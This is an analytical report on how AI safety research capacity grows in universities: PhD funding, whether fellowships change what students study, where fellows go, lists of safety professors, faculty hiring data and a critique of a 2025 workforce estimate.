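### Students paid from a professor's grant

Because professors pay many PhD students from research grants, a funder can support many safety students without naming one of them.

Several large programs fund AI safety research. The US National Science Foundation began its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program in 2023, with Open Philanthropy sharing the cost. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gives grants for research on the science of AI safety. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project supports university teams and other researchers. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety.

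Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. That is over 16 times what the donor spent on all five fellowship classes. Much of the money goes to organizations that train no PhD students. If a tenth of it paid for students, at $100,000 a year each including tuition and university overhead, it would support 150 students for a year, nearly three times the 53 people whom the two American fellowships have supported since 2018.

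PhD students paid from a professor's AI safety grant rarely appear in any count because the grant announcement gives only the professor's name, the project and the amount. The professor chooses the students later, and one student's pay may come from a safety grant for two years, from teaching for a year and from a robotics grant after that. Universities have this information in their payroll records but don't publish it. Paper acknowledgments list some of the funders, but not how many months of a student's pay each one covered. Funders could fill much of the gap by asking each professor to report how many student-years a grant paid for.

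One-off grants to students are nearly as hard to count. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) list includes $41,869 for an anonymous student's third and fourth years of a machine-learning PhD, with a focus on AI forecasting. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, spent about $1.77 million on early-career work and study (2021) outside its fellowship classes. It now supports doctoral students in a similar way through *Career development and transition funding*, which accepts applications all year from people at any career stage who want to reduce global catastrophic risks. The programme sets no target for the number of grants and names only a few past recipients, so the donor no longer provides a yearly figure as it did when it published a class of PhD fellows every spring.

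Company funding for safety PhDs is also hard to count. Google (2025) gave over $10 million to 255 PhD students in 35 countries and 12 research domains. Some of them may well work on safety, but the program does not reserve places for it. OpenAI has a fellowship with "safety" in its name, but it runs only from September 2026 to February 2027, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. Counting fellowships by title would group this five-month program with funding for five-year PhDs.

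### Would the fellows have worked on safety anyway?

A funded place adds a safety researcher only if the student would not otherwise have researched safety. Suppose a funder supports ten students. Eight would have done PhDs on university money anyway, six in safety and two in other areas of AI, and the remaining two would have taken jobs. The funder has added four safety students, even though it has ten fellows. Universities also save the eight stipends they would have paid, and can spend that money on students in any subject.

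The selection rules make a low figure likely for the American fellowships. Applicants had to show an interest in AI's long-term effects or a plan for existential safety research, and the easiest way to do so was to have already started such work. Four members of Open Philanthropy's 2022 class already had ties to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, so the fellowship did not bring them into the field. Cynthia Chen and Lauro Langosco had been interns there, Erik Jenner had worked with the center on reward learning, and its founder, Stuart Russell, was one of Laidlaw's supervisors.

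Strong applicants to machine-learning programs also tend to receive offers of university funding. Bergal announced that students who already had money from another source were welcome, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's first round topped up existing stipends to its $40,000 maximum. These students already have a funded place, but a fellowship can free them from teaching, or from a grant that ties them to their supervisor's subject. It can also raise their income considerably, since the King's stipend was worth only about $27,000. The freedom to choose a subject could matter a great deal to a student whose supervisor has no safety grant but is willing to supervise the topic.

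Coefficient Giving's current rule addresses this problem more directly. The funder looks for applicants who cannot find enough money elsewhere, or whose other funding restricts their research or requires a lot of teaching, and it may reject strong candidates who already have equivalent support. This should raise the share of grants that change what recipients do. Cecil Abungu, a recipient doing a PhD on law and AI at Cambridge, said that without his grant he would probably have had to fund the PhD through other work, which suggests that the grant gave him more time for research rather than bringing him into the field.

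British centers probably have more influence over what their students study, because a student who wants one of their places has to propose a project that fits the center's subject. A computer science graduate with no prior interest in safety might apply simply because the place is funded. Aligned students get their money from another source, so some might have done much the same PhD in the same department without the center. Joining it makes them visible as safety students, which can inflate counts of safety PhDs in the same way that relabeling inflates keyword counts.

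Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection would give a much better answer. The two groups would have similar records and ambitions, and Open Philanthropy had nearly 400 applicants in 2021. An evaluator could check five years later how many in each group were doing safety research. None of the five programs seems to have published such a comparison. The test would be weak because the groups are small. If 80% of the 41 fellows and 60% of 41 runners-up were working on safety, the difference would only just reach statistical significance.

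### Where fellows go afterwards

Outcome data for PhD fellows consist mostly of individual cases. The Future of Life Institute lists papers by its fellows and reports that Zhijing Jin, from its class of 2022, is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. The Safe and Trusted AI center reports in its student news that Israel Mason-Williams, an aligned student, won a place on the Talos Fellowship in 2025. Funders choose which successes to publish, so we can't calculate a success rate from these cases. Many fellows also haven't had time to finish their degrees.

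The largest set of figures covers programs much shorter than a PhD, such as MATS. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay examined the profiles of 647 people from nine AI safety and governance fellowships. About 80% were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Another group, about 4.5%, worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. Clay made these estimates quickly, without a formal definition of safety work, and called them directional.

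The true rate is probably lower than 80%, because Clay could include only people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left for unrelated jobs have less reason to mention it. If a third of all participants were missing and only 40% of those had stayed in the field, the overall rate would be about 67%. Clay also found that 21.5% of the group had done at least one other fellowship, so adding up the programs' totals would count many people more than once. He did not determine how many would have entered the field without a fellowship.

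PhD fellows could well take a different career path, since a doctorate qualifies them for university posts and for well-paid research jobs in companies. The Future of Life Institute has tried to influence that choice by requiring its fellows to agree to donate half of their gross pay, including stock, to charity if they join a company such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI within two years of finishing, even on a safety team. The institute considers such moves harmful on balance. The pledge may keep some fellows in universities, but it may also discourage students who want the option of a company job from applying. With two or three fellows a year, it would be very hard to tell which effect is larger.

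## Tenure-track hiring in AI safety

There seems to be no register of AI safety professors. Universities publish staff lists, but each uses its own subject headings, few of which match AI safety. Anyone who wants to count these professors has to combine voluntary lists, job advertisements and a survey of departments.

The closest thing to a register is AI Watch, a website that records positions at AI safety organizations. It does not single out professors, and 6,172 of its roughly 9,060 positions have no end date, in some cases because people still hold them. It lists 534 positions that began in 2023 but only 32 that began in 2024, presumably because its compilers had stopped adding most new positions rather than because hiring had collapsed.

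### Two lists of professors

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Community* page lists academics who want to keep AI safe even if it surpasses people at almost every task. The page listed 34 faculty members in April 2024 and 64 by November 2026, which is growth of about 28% a year. Twenty-eight are assistant professors. Thirty-six of the 64 work in the United States, 11 in Britain, 7 in continental Europe, 6 in Canada and 4 in Australia. None works in China, although Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences rank second and third in Georgetown's count of safety articles.

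Professors have to apply to join the list, and the page invites those who want funding for PhD students or postdocs to apply. The list can therefore grow because professors hear about the money, even if no university hires anyone. Only 14 of the 30 people added since April 2024 are assistant professors. The others include Elad Hazan at Princeton and Philip Torr at Oxford, who were full professors long before then.

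The institute removed nobody from its list in those two and a half years. It still lists David Krueger, an alignment researcher, at Cambridge, although he moved to the University of Montreal in 2024. A list that only gains names will show growth even if as many people leave the field as enter it.

The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours has a directory called *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*, on which it collects feedback. The directory lists 58 people, including 13 under truthful and honest AI and 11 under interpretability. Because it is meant to help students find a supervisor, it includes professors who might take on a safety topic but are known for other work, such as David Blei at Columbia, who is best known for statistical models of text.

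Only 19 people are on both lists, so together the lists name 103. The small overlap suggests that many more are on neither. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch are marked. The same method works for lists:

estimated total = (names on first list × names on second list) / names on both

This gives 64 × 58 / 19, or about 195 professors. Chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 135 to 250. The method also assumes that being on one list makes a professor no more likely to be on the other, which is doubtful. Well-known professors are more likely to be on both lists, which makes the estimate too low, but the lists define safety differently, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. The estimate supports little more than the conclusion that neither list is close to complete.

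University directories vary too much to fill the gap. The University of Edinburgh groups supervisors under "trustworthiness, ethics, safety, security and privacy", including a professor of cybersecurity who works on blockchains and a professor of quantum programming. The University of Oxford's *Keyword listing for 'AI safety'* includes Raphaël Millière, an associate professor of philosophy, whom a search of computer science departments would miss.

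### What departments advertise

Job advertisements show what a department wanted before it knew who would apply. Craig Wills, a computer scientist at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, has analyzed advertisements for tenure-track posts in computer science every year for over a decade. For posts starting in 2024, he read advertisements that 423 institutions published between August and mid-November 2023, and estimated that they were seeking 879 professors (Wills 2023, *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches*).

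The total is approximate because a fifth of the institutions did not state how many positions they had. Wills counted "multiple positions" as four at the top 100 American graduate schools and three elsewhere. He divided each position equally among the subjects in its advertisement, so one advertised in security, robotics and AI would add a third of a position to each. AI, data mining and machine learning together accounted for 21% of the positions with a stated subject, up from 18% a year earlier.

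AI safety is not in Wills's list of subjects, which he compiled from 1,508 mentions. The list does include responsible AI, explainable AI, and AI ethics and fairness, which are closer to the broad sense of safety. Some advertisements may have mentioned safety in wording that Wills grouped under another term. But if departments had been seeking many alignment researchers, he would probably have listed the subject separately, as he did with generative AI.

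AI's share of advertisements has risen since then, but the total number of posts has fallen. The recruitment website Academic Jobs' *AI and Tech Roles Dominating Faculty Searches in Higher Education* reports 588 tenure-track posts at 311 institutions for 2026, with 29% in AI. These figures probably come from a later edition of the same analysis, since the article also reports a 33% fall from 2024, and 588 is 33% below 879. If the percentages applied to every post, the number of AI posts would have fallen slightly, from about 185 in 2024 to 171 in 2026, despite AI's record share.

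Safety accounts for 6% to 8% of recent papers at the three main machine-learning conferences. If departments hired safety researchers in the same proportion, 171 AI posts would produce about 10 to 14 safety hires. This is a rough guess, because advertisements for AI professors rarely commit the department to a particular area of AI.

### How many posts departments fill

The Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments, surveys them each year about staff, students and degrees. Its *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers departments in the United States and Canada that award PhDs. These departments tried to fill 388 assistant professorships and filled 303, according to the survey's results on staff, *Faculty Growth & Attrition*. Across all types of post, the most common reason for a vacancy was that candidates had turned down the offer.

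Among the 89 departments that reported every year, the number of assistant professors rose by about 29% from 2020 to 2024, then fell by 6.6% in 2025. The numbers of associate and full professors also fell that year, so safety researchers were looking for posts while faculty numbers were falling overall. *April CRN 2025* (Computing Research News, 2025) reported that uncertainty over federal research money was affecting faculty hiring, after the National Science Foundation briefly paused payments and grant reviews. The blog Computational Complexity (2025) expected hiring to slow further because a weak job market for graduates would reduce student numbers and therefore the need for professors. Departments nonetheless planned to have 11.5% more assistant professors a year later.

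The survey's staff figures are not broken down by research subject, so they cannot show how many of the 303 work on safety. They do provide a baseline for the Future of Life Institute's list. Twenty-four of its 28 assistant professors are at American or Canadian universities, where 105 departments reported 1,475 assistant professors. The 24 equal 1.6% of that total, far below safety's share of conference papers. But this understates safety's share of AI faculty, because most computing professors do not work on AI. If a quarter of the 1,475 do, the 24 would equal 6.5% of them, about the same as safety's share of papers. A few of the 24 work outside computing, and many safety researchers never joined the list, so either percentage could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

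### New posts, new people and changes of subject

A university can gain a safety professor in three ways. It can advertise a post for safety, hire someone for a general post who happens to work on safety, or already employ a professor who takes up the subject. These examples come from four countries:

| Person or post | University | Year | How safety came in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt | Berkeley, United States | 2019 | New hire already in the field |
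| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | MIT, United States | 2021 | New hire already in the field |
| Florian Tramèr | ETH Zurich, Switzerland | 2022 | New hire in machine-learning security |
| Yaodong Yang | Peking University, China | 2022 | New hire who built an alignment group |
| Max Tegmark | MIT, United States | about 2022 | Established physicist who started an interpretability group |
| Shi Feng | George Washington University, United States | 2024 | New hire who works on language-model safety |
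| Zhijing Jin | University of Toronto, Canada | 2025 | New hire and former safety fellow |
| Two assistant professorships | College of the Holy Cross, United States | 2026 | Advertised with ethics as one of several priorities |
| Three tenured or tenure-track posts | Boston University, United States | 2026–27 | Advertised in AI and data science, without safety in the titles |

The two advertisements show that a job title may not be enough to identify a safety hire. The College of the Holy Cross's *Two Tenure-Track Faculty Positions in Computer Science* was open to every specialty but gave priority to candidates who work on computer systems, consider ethical or social issues, or complement the existing staff. Candidates in the ethics group could also be considered for a named professorship. A broad count of safety posts might include this advertisement, but the college could fill both positions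 with experts on operating systems. The posts on Boston University's *Faculty Positions* page include an endowed chair of artificial intelligence and an assistant professorship in human-centered data science and AI. A safety researcher could apply for either post, but a count by title would miss the hire if they got it.

Most of the people in the table were new hires who already had a research interest in safety. Hadfield-Menell had studied at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI before he went to MIT. Berkeley hired Steinhardt into its statistics department, so an analysis of computer science advertisements would have missed his post. Whether Tramèr counts in the narrow sense depends on which systems he attacks.

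Max Tegmark had been a professor at MIT for well over a decade before his group took up interpretability, so MIT gained a safety group without creating a faculty position. Established professors who switch to safety probably account for much of the growth in papers, since they already have students and money to redirect.

Moves between universities can also inflate a count of hires. Krueger would be counted once when Cambridge hired him in 2021 and again when he moved to Montreal in 2024, but the field gained only one professor. Such moves are common. The Computing Research Association found that 34% of new assistant professors whose previous position was known came from another university.

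The total depends almost entirely on the rule:

| Rule | Count |
|---|---|
| Subjects called "AI safety" in Wills's analysis of posts for 2024 | 0 |
| People on both lists of professors | 19 |
| Assistant professors on the Future of Life Institute's list | 28 |
| Everyone on the Future of Life Institute's faculty list | 64 |
| People on either list | 103 |
| Estimate from the overlap | about 195 |

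### From a hire to the first graduates

Suppose a university hires a safety professor who starts in the fall of 2026, takes two PhD students a year and needs five years to train each one. The first two students will graduate in 2031 if they start at the same time as the professor, or in 2032 if the professor can recruit only after arriving. By the end of 2036 the professor will have trained 10 or 12 people.

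Two graduates a year is well above normal. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* reports that the median department produces 0.45 doctorates per tenure-track professor per year. At that rate, the new professor would have two or three graduates by the end of 2036. New enrollments in computer science PhDs also fell by 15% in 2025, which could make it harder to recruit students.

About a third of new computing PhDs with known jobs go into academia, and many of those start as postdocs. If one of the first graduates spends two years as a postdoc and becomes a professor in 2033 or 2034, their first students will finish between about 2038 and 2040.

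Papers respond much sooner. Here are the earliest dates at which each measure could show a full response to the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022:

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| First full round of advertisements for professors | August–November 2023 |
| First conferences for which all authors had most of a year | 2024 |
| Professors from that round start work | Fall 2024 |
| Their first students enter | Fall 2024 or 2025 |
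| Their first students graduate | 2029 or 2030 |
| Their tenure reviews | About 2030 |

By the time ChatGPT appeared, most departments had already advertised the posts that would start in 2023. AI's share of advertisements rose from 18% to 21% in the following round, which fits this timetable. By 2024, when the professors hired in that round were just arriving, safety's share of papers at the three main machine-learning conferences had already risen from 1.5% to 4.2%. Those papers must have come from people already working or studying at universities and companies. Apart from students who transferred partway through a degree, nobody has yet earned a PhD under a professor hired in that round.

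### Departures to companies and governments

Few computing professors leave for industry. Of the 267 departures that the Computing Research Association recorded in 2025, 105 were retirements, 101 were moves to other academic jobs and 20 were moves to non-academic jobs. The departments employed at least 3,571 tenure-track and tenured professors, so even if all 20 came from that group, fewer than 0.6% left for non-academic jobs. That year, departments hired 55 people from industry, although many took teaching posts.

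Safety professors seem to leave more often than computing professors overall, and for a few well-known employers. Samuel Bowman of New York University went to Anthropic, while Anca Dragan of Berkeley and Samuel Albanie of Cambridge went to Google DeepMind. All three were among the 34 people on the Future of Life Institute's list in April 2024, so at least three of the 34 (about 9%) went to these two companies. This share can't be compared directly with the annual rate for all computing professors, because the moves took place over several years and the list is not a random sample. The institute still lists all three under their universities.

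A professor who takes leave keeps the university post, so the Taulbee Survey would normally not count the move as a departure. Leave may affect students almost as much as a departure, because a supervisor who spends most of the week at a company has less time for them. Government institutes also share staff with universities. Yarin Gal and Christopher Summerfield, both professors at Oxford, took on senior research roles at Britain's AI Security Institute while keeping their university positions.

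Higher pay attracts researchers to industry. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that PhD students live on about $40,000 a year, while hedge funds can offer new graduates in these subjects more than $1 million. Hedge funds were the best-paying employers for these graduates until recently, and AI companies now compete for the same people. According to Inside Higher Ed, Uber hired 40 people from Carnegie Mellon's robotics center in 2015, with bonuses in the hundreds of thousands of dollars and doubled salaries.

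But high pay outside universities may not be the cause of the shortage of professors. A CSET report covered in the same Inside Higher Ed article found that AI experts were still interested in academic careers. It attributed the shortage to universities hiring too slowly as student numbers grew. The report predates the offers that Fortune described in 2025, so pay may matter more now. The Taulbee figures fit both explanations, since candidates often turned down offers but the survey does not record whether they went to a company or another university.

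Professors may also leave for access to computing power and unreleased models, especially if they study deception or control in the most capable systems. No survey seems to separate this motive from pay. Those who move to a leading AI company usually get both higher pay and better access, so even they might struggle to say which mattered more.

### Universities in the 2025 workforce estimate

An estimate published in September 2025 put the AI safety workforce at about 620 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers make one) in technical research and 489 in governance, policy and advocacy. A similar estimate for 2022 had about 300 and 100. The compiler of the 2025 estimate used an AI research tool to find organizations, then estimated their staff sizes from their websites.

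Seventeen of the active technical organizations are university centers, professors' groups or student teams. Together they have about 136 people, or 22% of the technical total. The largest, Stanford's Center for AI Safety, has 20 people, compared with 50 at Britain's AI Security Institute. Four non-technical university centers add 53 people, which brings universities to 17% of the whole workforce. An employee of one of these four, Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought only about a quarter of its 25 people worked on the most relevant topics.

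Of the 30 technical organizations that the estimate dates to 2023 or later, only two, Feng's group in Washington and one at Charles University in Prague, are at universities. This suggests that universities have almost stopped adding groups, but some of the dates are unreliable. The list dates Steinhardt's and Krueger's groups to 2016, when both men were still PhD students. It also includes the nonprofit Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other.

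A bigger problem is that the compiler searched for organizations, which most professors do not run. A new company has a name, a website and a staff page, but a professor with four students working on jailbreaks may have only a personal web page that never mentions AI safety. An academic who works on technical safety raised this objection, and the compiler agreed that the estimate measures the number of people at safety organizations. Most of the 103 people on the two lists of professors have no entry for their groups. If each of the 103 had four people working on safety, that would make 412 people, three times the estimate's total for universities.

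The number of papers also implies a much larger workforce. The ten conferences that Silva and Oduro studied accepted 1,282 safety papers in 2025, about two for every person in the technical estimate. If the average paper had five authors and each author contributed to two papers, about 3,200 people would have written them. Many of them work on safety for only part of the year, so the full-time equivalent would be lower. Even so, the estimate must omit many researchers, many of them probably students and professors, whose groups are the hardest to find in such a search.

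Chinese universities are probably the largest gap. The technical list includes only one, Peking University, through Yang's group of 10. Searching in Chinese, starting with the departments that publish the most safety articles, would be a better way to find the rest than relying on their professors to apply to an American nonprofit.
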